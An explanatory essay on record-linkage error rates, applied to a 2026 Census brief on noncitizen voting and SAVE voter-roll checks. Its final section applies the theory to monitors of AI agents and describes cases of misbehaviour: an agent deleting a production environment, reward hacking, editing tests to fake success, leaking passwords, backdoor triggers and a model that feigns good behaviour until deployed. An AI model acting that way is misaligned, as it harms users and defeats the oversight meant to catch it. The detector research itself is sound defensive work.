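Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, took records whose numbers the system had already verified. They removed the numbers, ran the records through each module separately, and counted a false match whenever the new key differed from the verified one. The test covered about 53 million Medicare records, 2.8 million Indian Health Service records, and two commercial files of 211 million and 180 million records.

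| Search module | What it compares | Medicare | Indian Health Service | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoSearch | name, birth date and address, in the area given on the record | 0.005% | 0.050% | 0.185% |
| ZIP3 Adjacency | the same, in neighbouring areas | 1.174% | 0.442% | 1.402% |
| Name Search | name, sex and birth date, without the address | 0.262% | 0.714% | 4.177% |
| Date of Birth Search | the same, allowing for swapped names and other slips | 0.177% | 0.392% | 6.604% |

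These rates are shares of the links each module made, so they are not comparable with μ. Since every record had a verified key, the test also measures missed links. GeoSearch found the right key for 98.8% of the Medicare records but only 83% of the larger commercial file.

Layne and colleagues warn that the high commercial rates are deceptive. One vendor supplied no day of birth, and the other left half of its birth dates blank and put 13% on the first of the month. In normal use, few records reach the last two modules because an earlier one has usually found a key, but those that do are presumably the hardest to match. The test also used only records with a verified number, whose names and birth dates are probably unusually accurate. The researchers say that files with no Social Security numbers and poorer data need more study.

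### Estimating errors from the scores

If nobody has the truth for the files at hand, the scores may still contain some information about it. Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin proposed a method in 1995 that treats the scores of linked pairs as a mixture of two overlapping humps, a high one for true matches and a low one for false matches. Pairs with known answers from an earlier linkage determine the general shape of each hump. The computer then finds the positions, widths and relative sizes that best fit the new scores. If w is the share of false pairs in the mixture, and F and T are the shares of false and true pairs that score above the threshold, then

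false share of links = wF / [wF + (1 − w)T]

Suppose that 20% of the pairs are false and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, around a mean of 10 for false pairs and 30 for true pairs. A threshold of 20 accepts 2.3% of the false pairs and 97.7% of the true ones, so about 0.6% of the resulting links are false. Raising the threshold to 25 reduces the share of false links to 0.04%, but the rule then rejects 16% of the true pairs.

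Layne and colleagues tried this method on their own data, where they could compare its estimates with the truth, and it did badly. For the main passes of GeoSearch on Medicare records, the model predicted that 2.2% of links would be false, but the actual figure was 0.004%. For the Date of Birth Search on commercial records, it predicted 1.7% against an actual 6.6%. The method needs scores that form bell curves, but most of these records had complete data and received almost the same score, which produced tall spikes.

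Resnick and Asher's alternative uses m and u directly, without assuming any shape for the score distribution. It starts with a guess at the number of true matches and uses Bayes' rule to turn each pair's likelihood ratio into a match probability. Adding the probabilities over all pairs gives a new estimate of that number, and the calculation is repeated until the estimate stops changing.

Here is an invented example with a million pairs.

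| Comparison vector | m | u | Pairs in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields agree | 80% | 0.01% | 900 |
| Some agree | 18% | 1% | 10,170 |
| None agree | 2% | 98.99% | 988,930 |

A first guess of 2,000 matches leads to an estimate of 1,241, then 1,065, and eventually 1,000. At that point each pair in the top row has an 89% chance of being a match. If the rule links only those pairs, we can estimate without checking any of them that about 100 of its 900 links are false and that it misses 200 of the 1,000 matches.

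But the estimate is only as accurate as m and u. Suppose relatives in the file make full agreement between different people four times as common as in the table. The top row would then contain 1,200 pairs, 400 of them false. The same calculation with the old u would give about 100 false links, or 8% of the total, when the true share is 33%.

Resnick and Asher tested their method on simulated files with between four and ten fields. Over the full range of settings, its estimates of the share of links that were false bore little relation to the true share, but they were quite accurate in files with eight or ten fields, two million pairs and 2.5% matches. A simulated gold standard did worse in those files, apparently because errors in its identifier were about as common as the false links it was supposed to count. The simulation made all the fields independent, so it could not show what happens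 when relatives or namesakes break that assumption.

The example with 1,200 pairs also suggests why the problem may have no general solution. Those pairs could be 1,100 matches and 100 coincidences, or 800 matches and 400 coincidences, and the count alone can't distinguish the two cases. Winkler (2007), in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, argues that estimating both error rates is "likely impossible" in general without training data (pairs whose true status is known), and exceptionally difficult even with it. Winkler's method estimates only false matches, in files where the true matches are well separated from the other pairs.

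One way around this problem is to use a fact about the files that the pairwise counts leave out. In *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) consider two files that cover exactly the same people, with no duplicates, so each record in the first file has exactly one true partner in the second. A record's neighbours are the records in the second file that resemble it closely enough. Its true partner is a neighbour with probability p, and the number of neighbours that belong to other people roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean c.

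A record has an average of p + c neighbours, where p is the chance that its true partner is among them and c is the average number of coincidental neighbours. Different values of p and c can give the same average, but the share of records with no neighbours helps tell them apart. If p is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the average is 1.4 and about 6% of records have no neighbours. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.9, the average is still 1.4, but about 20% have none. Records with common names have more neighbours than those with rare names, so the model sorts records into classes with different values of p and c. The miss rate is 1 minus the average p. The method does not assume that fields are independent.

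Dasylva and colleagues tested the method on two administrative files with 23.9 million people in common, using a lax rule based on birth month and parts of the codes for surname and city. A hidden identifier showed that the rule missed 15.8% of the true pairs. Using the neighbours of only 895 records, the method gave estimates of 13.5% to 15.0%, depending on the number of classes. That is impressive, but the researchers had first used the identifier to restrict the test to people in both files. When officials compare a voter roll with immigration records, most voters should have no matching record, so the version tested here does not apply.

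### The Census Bureau's count of noncitizen voters

In August 2026 President Trump announced that the Census Bureau had proved that more than 24,000 noncitizens voted in 2020. The figure comes from the bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), a seven-page brief with no named authors. It classifies more than 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and about 24,000 (0.019%) as belonging to noncitizens.

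The analysts started with a commercial file of people recorded as having voted and used the Person Identification Validation System to assign them identification keys. They then looked for the same keys in federal records of noncitizens, such as green cards, visas, deportations, and tax numbers for people who cannot get a Social Security number. They counted anyone found there as a noncitizen unless other records showed that the person was already a citizen on election day.

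The brief describes two main safeguards. The analysts used only "high-confidence" classes of match, though the brief does not define these classes. They also screened for evidence of citizenship, such as a naturalisation oath, a US birth record or a passport dated before the election. Undated evidence also counted in the voter's favour. This screen cleared about 63,800 former green card holders who had naturalised before they voted.

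The screen protects against some mistakes. If the system wrongly attaches someone else's visa record to the key of a voter born in Ohio, the birth record should show that the voter is a citizen. But if the system gives that voter the key of a noncitizen with a similar name and birth date, the analysts will screen the noncitizen's records, find no evidence of citizenship, and wrongly count the vote as illegal.

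The brief cites the 2014 study but gives no error rate of its own, which is the most common criticism of it. The president of the firm that supplied the voter file told NPR (*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting on noncitizen*, 2026) that the file had no Social Security numbers, so the system had to rely on its search modules. Amy O'Hara, who used to run the Bureau's centre for administrative records, asked whether some matches were different people with the same name in the same state. The executive director of the American Statistical Association (2026) called on the Bureau to withdraw the brief, pointing out that the Bureau's own standards require it to publish what others need to replicate and evaluate an analysis.

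Justin Levitt, who co-wrote the early study of double voting, told News From The States that a false positive rate of 0.019% was "not unthinkable" and would reduce the total to zero. That is correct if a false positive means a citizen counted as a noncitizen. Levitt also noted, in a comment quoted by Richer, that most of the error rates in the 2014 study were higher than 0.019%. This comparison is less fair because those rates measure false matches, which add to the count only if the wrongly matched person is a noncitizen.

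Suppose that 7% of the people to whom the system wrongly matched voters were noncitizens. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has published the real one. The false match rate that would produce the whole count is then

24,000 / (128,000,000 × 0.07) = 0.27%

That would mean about 343,000 wrong matches, 24,000 of them to noncitizens. Eleven of the twelve rates in the 2014 table are above 0.019%, but only seven are above 0.27%. If 7% of wrong matches are again to noncitizens, some of those rates would have the following effects on 128 million voters.

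| Rate from the 2014 study | False match rate | Citizens wrongly counted as noncitizens |
|---|---|---|
| GeoSearch, Medicare | 0.005% | about 450 |
| GeoSearch, commercial | 0.185% | about 17,000 |
| Name Search, Medicare | 0.262% | about 23,000 |
| Name Search, commercial | 4.177% | about 374,000 |

So false matches could explain almost none of the 24,000 or nearly all of them, depending on which row is closest to what the analysts did. The last row can't be right, because it gives far more noncitizens than they found. If the 7% is about right, their false match rate was at most 0.27%, which is some evidence that the high-confidence matches were better than the worst ones in 2014, though the comparison doesn't show how much better. That limit also depends heavily on the 7%, and the true share could be higher. Because names vary with ethnicity, the system may be more likely to confuse a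 voter from an immigrant community with a noncitizen. If the share were 15%, a false match rate of 0.125% would be enough to explain all 24,000.

Even perfect matching would not fix missing citizenship records. Gabriel Sterling, who worked on Georgia's investigations of noncitizen voting, pointed out that the brief does not discuss derived citizens, people like Anthony Nel who became citizens through a parent and may have no oath or certificate on record. A passport issued before the election would clear them, but a first passport issued in 2022 apparently would not under the brief's rules, even if the voter had been a citizen since childhood.

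Democracy Docket's *Trump attempts to use U.S. Census Bureau to revive 2020 election lies* points out that proof of citizenship may exist but fail to link to the voter. If the screen missed 5% of naturalised voters, it would have left about 3,400 citizens in the count. Missing naturalisation records could explain all 24,000 only if the screen missed about 27% of these voters, which seems like a lot for this cause alone.

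The system can also miss noncitizens who voted. It would count such a voter among the 128 million if it matched them to a citizen. Without a high-confidence match, the voter's ballot would be among the 32 million that the analysts have not classified, at least 13 million of which are not in the commercial file. Michael Morse, one of the researchers on the Wisconsin study, told NPR that the reported rate was "entirely consistent with both types of error".

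In Georgia, the brief counts 400 noncitizen voters in 2020, while a state audit in 2024 found fewer than a dozen noncitizens who had ever voted there. The two figures are not strictly comparable because some people who voted in 2020 may have left the roll or naturalised by 2024. Georgia's Secretary of State has asked the Bureau to identify the 400 so that investigators can check them. Checking 400 people chosen at random from the national count would be enough to estimate that count's precision to within about five percentage points, provided investigators did not treat an unanswered letter as proof.

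## What did the 2025 and 2026 citizenship checks of US voter rolls show?

Georgia cannot investigate the Census Bureau's 400 noncitizen voters until it learns who they are. States that check their rolls with SAVE do get names, and by late 2026 officials had followed up on enough of them to give some idea of how often SAVE's flags are wrong.

SAVE dates from 1987, but election offices rarely used it before 2025. It charged for each query, checked one person at a time and required an immigration number that election offices seldom have. It also returned nothing on citizens born in the United States. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, removed these obstacles in 2025, according to Friedman and Orey (2026) in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. Election offices can now upload thousands of records at once for free and search by full Social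 Security number or just the last four digits. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

### How SAVE checks a voter

SAVE has no citizenship records of its own. It queries other agencies' databases, and the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) calls the results generally accurate but warns that those databases can be wrong or out of date. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* sets out the steps, based on USCIS records from December 2025:

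1. SAVE looks for signs of citizenship or noncitizenship in Social Security data.
2. If those data show that the voter was born abroad, SAVE tries the records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the State Department.
3. It can search the DHS files only with an "A-number", an immigration identifier that the Social Security Administration often lacks. Without one, the result may rest on the Social Security data alone.
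4. USCIS sends the state or county a list of potential noncitizens.

The table follows five kinds of voter through these steps, in simplified form.

| Voter | Social Security data | Other federal records | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the US | citizen | not needed | passes |
| Naturalised, A-number on file | born abroad | DHS files show the naturalisation | passes |
| Naturalised, no A-number on file | born abroad, old status | SAVE cannot search the DHS files | flag |
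| Citizen through a parent, no certificate | born abroad, old status | may show only a green card | flag |
| Noncitizen | born abroad | show a visa or green card, if found | flag |

The evidence can be the same for the last three voters. When it is, they have the same comparison vector, in Fellegi and Sunter's terms, so no threshold can flag the noncitizen without also flagging the two citizens. Only further evidence, such as an A-number or a passport record, can distinguish them.

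Recently naturalised people are the typical rare legitimate case in these checks, because many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the old status can stay on file until somebody updates it. The Social Security Administration has confirmed, in a letter described in the Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project*, that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that DHS launched the expanded tool while it was still adding data and before the tool could find voters' latest status. DHS later had to correct results it had given to at least five states.

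SAVE can also miss noncitizens. If Social Security data wrongly list someone as a citizen, the check may end at the first step. Nobody has published a miss rate for the new system.

### One flag in five, or four voters in 100,000

On 7 December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of how SAVE performs on voter rolls. The researchers gathered evidence from election offices and had detailed data for four jurisdictions. Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* reports that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the millions of voters it checked, and that 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens. The think tank considers the true share "likely higher". That is plausible, because flagged voters are usually counted as citizens only after somebody finds proof, so citizens who ignore the letter are still counted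 as possible noncitizens.

For every 100,000 voters checked, SAVE flags 18, of whom at least four are citizens. Competing claims about the system use different denominators, either all voters checked or only those flagged.

| Question | Answer | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| How many voters does SAVE flag? | 18 in 100,000 | voters checked |
| How many does it wrongly flag? | at least 4 in 100,000 | voters checked |
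| How many of its flags are wrong? | at least 22 in 100 | voters flagged |
| How often are USCIS staff right when they check by hand? | 98 in 100 | manual checks |

Defenders who cite 98% accuracy are using the last row, which cannot describe the automatic check. If SAVE wrongly flagged 2% of all voters, it would have flagged about 360,000 citizens in Texas, where it flagged only 2,724 people in total. If 2% of its flags were wrong, about 54 of those 2,724 people would be citizens, but Texas has confirmed nearly 600. Few voters may get a manual check at all, because the Fair Elections Center reports that, according to DHS documents, searches by Social Security number alone skip manual review.

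Critics of SAVE can also get its error rate wrong. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, gives a useful account of the study but writes that SAVE "misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens". States had run some 60 million voter names through SAVE by May 2026, according to The Washington Times, so one in five would be 12 million people, while the study's rates imply about 2,400.

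An error rate of four in 100,000 can make a fifth of the flags wrong because noncitizens are so rare on the rolls. At most 14 of every 100,000 voters checked were noncitizens whom SAVE flagged. The share of wrong flags, 22% here, would be higher in a state with fewer noncitizens on its roll. Utah audited its roll with SAVE in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones among more than two million records. At the study's false alarm rate, a roll of two million would produce about 80 wrong flags. With 52 correct flags, as in Utah, only 39% of all flags would be correct, though the check itself would be no worse.

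The risk of a false alarm is also very unequal. If foreign-born citizens made up a tenth of the voters checked and accounted for all the wrong flags, their risk would be four in 10,000, ten times the average, and presumably higher for those who naturalised recently. Everybody else would face no risk, which may help explain why the system seems harmless to many voters and alarming to others.

### Texas checks its own list

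Texas sent the 2,724 names to its counties in October 2025 without first checking them against the records of its own Department of Public Safety, The Fulcrum reported. That department issues driving licences and has seen many applicants' proof of citizenship. The state checked those records later, and in July 2026 it told counties to immediately reinstate any voter they had removed who had already shown the department proof of citizenship, according to *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026).

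By September the state had confirmed nearly 600 of the flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 others for investigation of possible noncitizen voting (Contreras 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

| Outcome | Voters | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as citizens | nearly 600 | 22% |
| Referred for investigation | 117 | 4% |
| Neither | about 2,000 | 74% |

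The first row matches the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure, but the match is weaker support than it seems if Texas supplied much of the study's data. The last row is difficult to interpret because it could include both noncitizens who registered but never voted and citizens whose proof nobody has found. If all 117 were noncitizens and the 2,000 were all citizens, the list's precision would be 4%. If the 2,000 were also all noncitizens, it would be 78%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published totals do not narrow the range.

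Travis County shows how much the results can depend on who checks and where. An early count found that 11 of the county's flagged voters had already given the state proof of citizenship. A later count found 65 of 97, or two-thirds. At the statewide share of 22%, the county would have had about 21 confirmed citizens, and chance can't explain a gap that large. Even so, the county has little effect on the statewide share, which would be about 20% without it.

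Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, acknowledged that SAVE contained some inaccurate information but told counties that most of its data agreed with the department's. That agreement counts in SAVE's favour, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sources' errors were independent. An immigrant who got both a Social Security number and a driving licence before naturalising may appear as a noncitizen in both files. Suppose each file is out of date for half of new citizens. Both files would be wrong for a quarter of them if the errors were independent, but for half if the same people had failed to update both.

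Comparing the list with state records was still well worth doing. It cleared more than a fifth of the voters on the list without requiring anything from them, and Texas could have done it before any county sent a letter.

### What other audits found

Some noncitizens do get onto voter rolls, as defenders of the checks say. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) reports that at least seven states identified some in the first half of 2026. SAVE also exposed the 14 mistaken registrations in Denton County, a clerical error that nobody had noticed.

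The numbers are small wherever officials have looked. The Iowa and Georgia figures below come from Votebeat (2025).

| Review | Registrations | Noncitizens found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2024 | nearly 2.3 million | 277 | 12 |
| Georgia, 2024 | more than 8 million | 20 | 0.2 |
| Utah, record-by-record review | 2.07 million | 1 | 0.05 |
| Utah, SAVE audit, 2026 | more than 2 million | 27, plus 25 likely | 1.3 to 2.6 |
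| Texas, SAVE check, 2025 | more than 18 million | at most about 2,100 | at most 12 |

Iowa's rate is about 50 times Georgia's. Some of that gap could be a real difference between the states, but the reviews also used different records and probably different standards of proof.

Utah's two reviews are the most informative pair because they cover nearly the same people. In the earlier one, officials spent months comparing every active registration with driving licence records and federal immigration databases, then checked doubtful cases by hand. Democracy Docket's *Utah reviewed its voter rolls for noncitizens. It found one* reports that they confirmed more than 99.9% of voters as citizens. Hundreds of records that had raised a flag turned out to have missing information or errors. The one noncitizen they found had never voted. (A separate clean-up had already found four others.)

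A record-by-record audit of this kind protects citizens well, because officials investigate doubtful records further before anyone loses a registration. It can still miss noncitizens. If the SAVE audit correctly identified its 27 noncitizens and all of them were on the roll during the earlier review, that review found only one of 28. It may have missed fewer, since some of the 27 could have registered between the two checks. Still, the later audit suggests that SAVE helped find noncitizens the first review missed, and that the first review's count of one was too low. Even 52 is a very small number in a file of two million, though the U.S. Census Bureau's brief puts Utah's noncitizen voters in 2020 at about 100.

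Federal records can also protect voters from less accurate rules. Iowa's first count, based on incomplete state data, was much higher than 277 and fell sharply when officials compared it with federal immigration records. In 2012 Florida began with a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens. According to PolitiFact, officials cut it to about 2,600 names, then 198, then 85, and the first list had included a Second World War veteran born in Brooklyn. If the final 85 were all noncitizens, the first list had a precision of 0.05%. SAVE's 78% is far higher, even though it is an upper limit.

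### A check, a letter or a removal

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that it can confirm most voters' citizenship, but that officials need to check its noncitizen results against other information. This verdict is moderately favourable, given that a year earlier the center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) had called the citizenship check nascent and untested.

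If 22% of flags are wrong and checking one costs $20 in staff time, the check is worth making whenever wrongly cancelling a registration does more than about $90 of harm. It is hard to imagine anyone putting the harm lower. If the true share of wrong flags is higher, the case for checking is stronger.

Sending a letter takes a county less work than investigating, but it leaves the voter to prove citizenship. In Denton County, 84 people received letters. Of these, 14 proved their citizenship and 56 lost their registrations because they didn't reply. If 22% of the 84 were citizens, or about 18 people, then about four citizens, including Anthony Nel, lost their registrations. If the share was two-thirds, as in Travis County, about 42 citizens did. If the county had checked state records first, the same people would have been flagged, but most of these losses might not have happened.

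In Missouri, state officials had local offices temporarily bar voters flagged by SAVE before trying to confirm the findings. A review band usually works in the opposite order, with officials checking a flagged case before acting on it. Missouri's approach still gives officials time to get more information, but the wait harms the voter, and the harm is serious if an election takes place during it.

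Telling agencies to investigate may not be enough. The Texas Civil Rights Project (2026) cites a 2017 report by the government's audit office on agencies that used SAVE to decide on benefits. From 2012 to 2016, most agencies that received a response calling for additional verification did not complete the required steps. An election office with a short list has less excuse, because a county with 97 flags can check every one. Nobody has an exact count of the citizens Texas counties removed because SAVE wrongly flagged them.

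### The courts and the future of the system

The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, sued DHS over the overhaul. In June 2026 a federal district court found that the 2025 changes violated federal privacy protections and blocked them, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports. States could no longer use the expanded system to check their voter rolls.

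On 25 September the Supreme Court lifted the block by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The order was temporary and left the lawsuit undecided, so use of the expanded system is lawful for now, but a later ruling could block it again.

The decision came too late to have much effect on the November midterms. Brittiney V (2026), in *The Court's Stay Puts a Flawed Citizenship Machine Back*, a newsletter article hostile to the ruling, notes that federal law still prohibited mass removals so close to the election, but not action on individual voters. Five weeks before the vote, News From The States reported in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters* (2026) that the administration's campaign had not produced any purges large enough to matter. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's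 Not as Big a Deal*, also expected the decision to have little effect on how elections run, though it might make the rolls slightly more accurate.

The Bipartisan Policy Center doubts that election offices can rely on SAVE in the long term unless Congress gives it clear legal authority for this use. In a second report on 7 December, which Stella also describes, it proposed adapting Help America Vote Verification. The Social Security Administration set up that system in 2004 to check people who give a Social Security number when they register, and it does not currently check citizenship. The think tank argues that, with a few changes and a clear law, the system could be more acceptable to election officials than SAVE and potentially more accurate. The legal advantage is clear, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The system would presumably start from the same citizenship data that the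 agency has called unreliable, and its records would also need updating before it could recognise a recently naturalised voter as a citizen.

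## How far does the theory carry over to detectors of anomalous AI behaviour?

Officials who check a voter roll know what they are looking for, because citizenship has a legal definition. Developers who monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) also have to look for misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. There was no attacker, so a detector of known attacks would have had nothing to match.

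A detector can use the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the servers it contacts, or the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It can also use the model's internal *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations often reveal reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) even when the visible text looks harmless. A detector that uses activations can also raise a flag before the user sees any text.

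Fellegi and Sunter's terms carry over fairly directly.

| Record linkage | Detection of AI misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| pair of records | *run*: everything an agent does on one task |
| comparison vector | features of the run, such as files opened, words in the reasoning, or activations |
| m: chance of the vector if both records describe one person | m: chance of the features if the agent is misbehaving |
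| u: chance of the vector if they describe different people | u: chance of the features if the work is legitimate |
| false match | false alarm |
| missed match | miss |
| possible link | run that goes to a person for review |

If a developer knows both m and u, the theorem applies unchanged, and the best rule flags the runs with the highest m/u. Developers can estimate m for familiar kinds of misbehaviour by provoking examples, but they can't do this for misbehaviour that nobody has seen, so its m is unknown. A pure anomaly detector uses only u and flags the runs that would be least probable if the work were legitimate.

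### What a detector assumes when it uses only u

Let x stand for the features of a run, and suppose the detector flags the run when u(x) is below some threshold τ.

1. If m has the same value c for every x, then m(x)/u(x) = c/u(x). This is above c/τ exactly when u(x) is below τ, so the detector is a likelihood-ratio test.
2. If m(x) is greater than m(y) for some x and y, let u(x) be very slightly greater than u(y). The detector then ranks y as more suspect, although x has the higher likelihood ratio.

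A detector that uses only u is sure to match the best rule only if m is constant over the chosen features. It can also match by luck, if m/u falls steadily as u rises. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) proves that when m is constant, so that anomalies are uniformly distributed over all possible features, flagging the least probable cases is the most powerful test at any given false alarm rate.

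Real misbehaviour is unlikely to be uniform. Here is an invented example for a coding agent, with the least probable kind of run at the top.

| What happens in the run | u (share of legitimate runs) | m (share of harmful runs) | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends passwords to an outside server | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| The agent retries a broken download thousands of times | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
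| The agent edits the tests that check its own code | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| The agent edits code and runs the tests | 98.49% | 58.5% | 0.6 |

The anomaly detector flags rows from the top down. At a false alarm rate of 0.51%, it flags the first two rows and catches 1.5% of harmful runs. The best rule would flag the first row and half of the third, catching 21% with the same number of false alarms. The endless download is strange, but it is equally common in both kinds of run, so it isn't evidence of harm. It still ranks above the edited tests, which look bland but are a good way to fake success. This ranking amounts to assuming that each of the four patterns accounts for a quarter of all misbehaviour.

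*TMT* (2026) studies robot models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, and that an attacker has trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. An attack is easy to notice if it makes the robot fumble its grip, but harder to notice if the robot moves plausibly towards the wrong object. A harmless run on an unfamiliar task can also look quite unlike anything in the reference data.

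The choice of features, including the scale they are measured on, also affects which runs look anomalous. Suppose that as many legitimate runs transfer between 1 and 2 megabytes as transfer between 1,000 and 2,000. The large transfers have a thousandth of the density per megabyte, so they look very anomalous on that scale, but on a scale of doublings both groups have the same density and look equally ordinary. The likelihood ratio m/u is the same on both scales, because changing the scale multiplies m and u by the same factor. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of normal cases, so choosing one involves an assumption about what an anomaly is. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, calls this kind of limit a "no free lunch" principle and argues that strong prior knowledge of the task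 can overcome it, as in many industrial inspections.

Developers who have a large number of unlabelled runs can do somewhat better. If a share π of those runs is harmful, the frequency of a pattern among them, divided by its frequency among known-good runs, is

(1 − π) + π × m/u

This ratio rises with m/u, so it ranks runs in the best possible order without an estimate of m. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a physics paper, recommends essentially the same ratio as a substitute when the alternative is unknown. But π is usually tiny. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the password pattern above would appear about 101 times in a million unlabelled runs and 100 times in a million good ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) reports that tests of this type lose performance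 when anomalies are scarce.

### Thresholds taken from known-good runs

Without m, a detector's designers can't calculate a threshold from costs. The usual remedy is to score runs that people believe to be good and set the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. For instance, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, suggest a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples. Statisticians express the same idea with a p-value, which here is the share of legitimate runs that look at least as strange as the new one. For legitimate runs, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, so flagging those below 5% gives a false alarm rate of 5%, as *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) explains.

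This false alarm rate corresponds to Fellegi and Sunter's μ, and controlling it without knowing anything about misbehaviour is a real achievement. But the size of the trusted sample limits how strict the threshold can be. Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted examples in their tests of language models. Even a threshold set above all of those examples' scores would have an expected false alarm rate of one in 314. If one run in 10,000 were harmful and the detector caught every harmful run, there would still be about 32 false alarms for each harmful run.

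The quantile also gives no information about misses. In the coding example, the threshold had a false alarm rate of 0.51% and a miss rate of 98.5%, but it would have missed no harmful runs if all of them had involved stolen passwords.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sets a threshold of this kind at 1.645 standard deviations above the benign average, which marks the top 5% of a bell curve. In a model trained to exploit automatic graders, a group of inputs that disclosed how such a grader worked scored 8.9 standard deviations above the average, but the test pool contained only one relevant group for this model.

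Known-good runs also go out of date. Suppose scores for legitimate work follow a bell curve and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If developers then give the agent a new type of task on which its ordinary scores are one standard deviation higher, the false alarm rate on those tasks rises to 26%. An upgrade that lowered ordinary scores by the same amount would cut the rate to 0.4%, and developers could easily mistake the drop in alarms for better behaviour. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that adjusts itself to recent scores. This would keep the number of flags steady, but if misbehaviour became more common, the threshold would rise too.

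### Did the output arise for the normal reason?

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed looking for a different kind of anomaly. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. In every training example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same pictures because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. No threshold on the predicted pictures can separate the two cases.

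Christiano's plan is to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts a diamond on the trusted examples. A detector would then check whether this explanation also accounts for the prediction on each new input, and flag the input if the model predicts a diamond for some other reason.

This method looks for a model handling an input in an unusual way, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model can process a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. If the method worked, it would avoid flagging many rare but legitimate cases, and it might catch a harmful run whose visible behaviour looked normal.

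However, it is hard to say what counts as the normal reason. If a medical AI cures a patient with a new drug, the patient is healthy for a reason that never came up in training, but this is no cause for alarm. The opposite problem could arise with a model that behaves well in training only to survive, then turns against its developers once they deploy it. One could argue that it acted for its usual reason, because it pursued the same goal throughout. ARC hopes that the good and bad behaviour would still come from distinguishable mechanisms.

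One ARC researcher writes in a more recent overview that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work has mostly been deprioritized. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

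### Detectors built from activations

Experimenters have mostly tried something simpler, which is to check whether the activations themselves look unusual. They run trusted prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer as a long vector a, and calculate the average ā and the covariance matrix C, which describes how the numbers vary together. The score for a new prompt is its *Mahalanobis distance* D from the average:

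D² = (a − ā)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − ā)

For a single number instead of a vector, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If legitimate activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, log u equals a constant minus D²/2. Ranking by D is then the same as ranking by u alone, which assumes that m is constant. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman objects that this method treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. ARC would prefer to look for outliers only among the features that explain why the model performs well.

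EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" models. It trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable shortcut when it named Bob. In one arithmetic task, the model always adds one to the first digit of a sum if the prompt names Bob. The detectors were trained on answers to easy questions that named Alice, then tested on detecting answers to hard questions that named Bob.

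Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives an average of 0.95 for the first version of the experiment, but a detector could do well in that version using the name alone. When the group used 16 names of each type and tested on names that weren't in the trusted data, the best average fell to 0.87.

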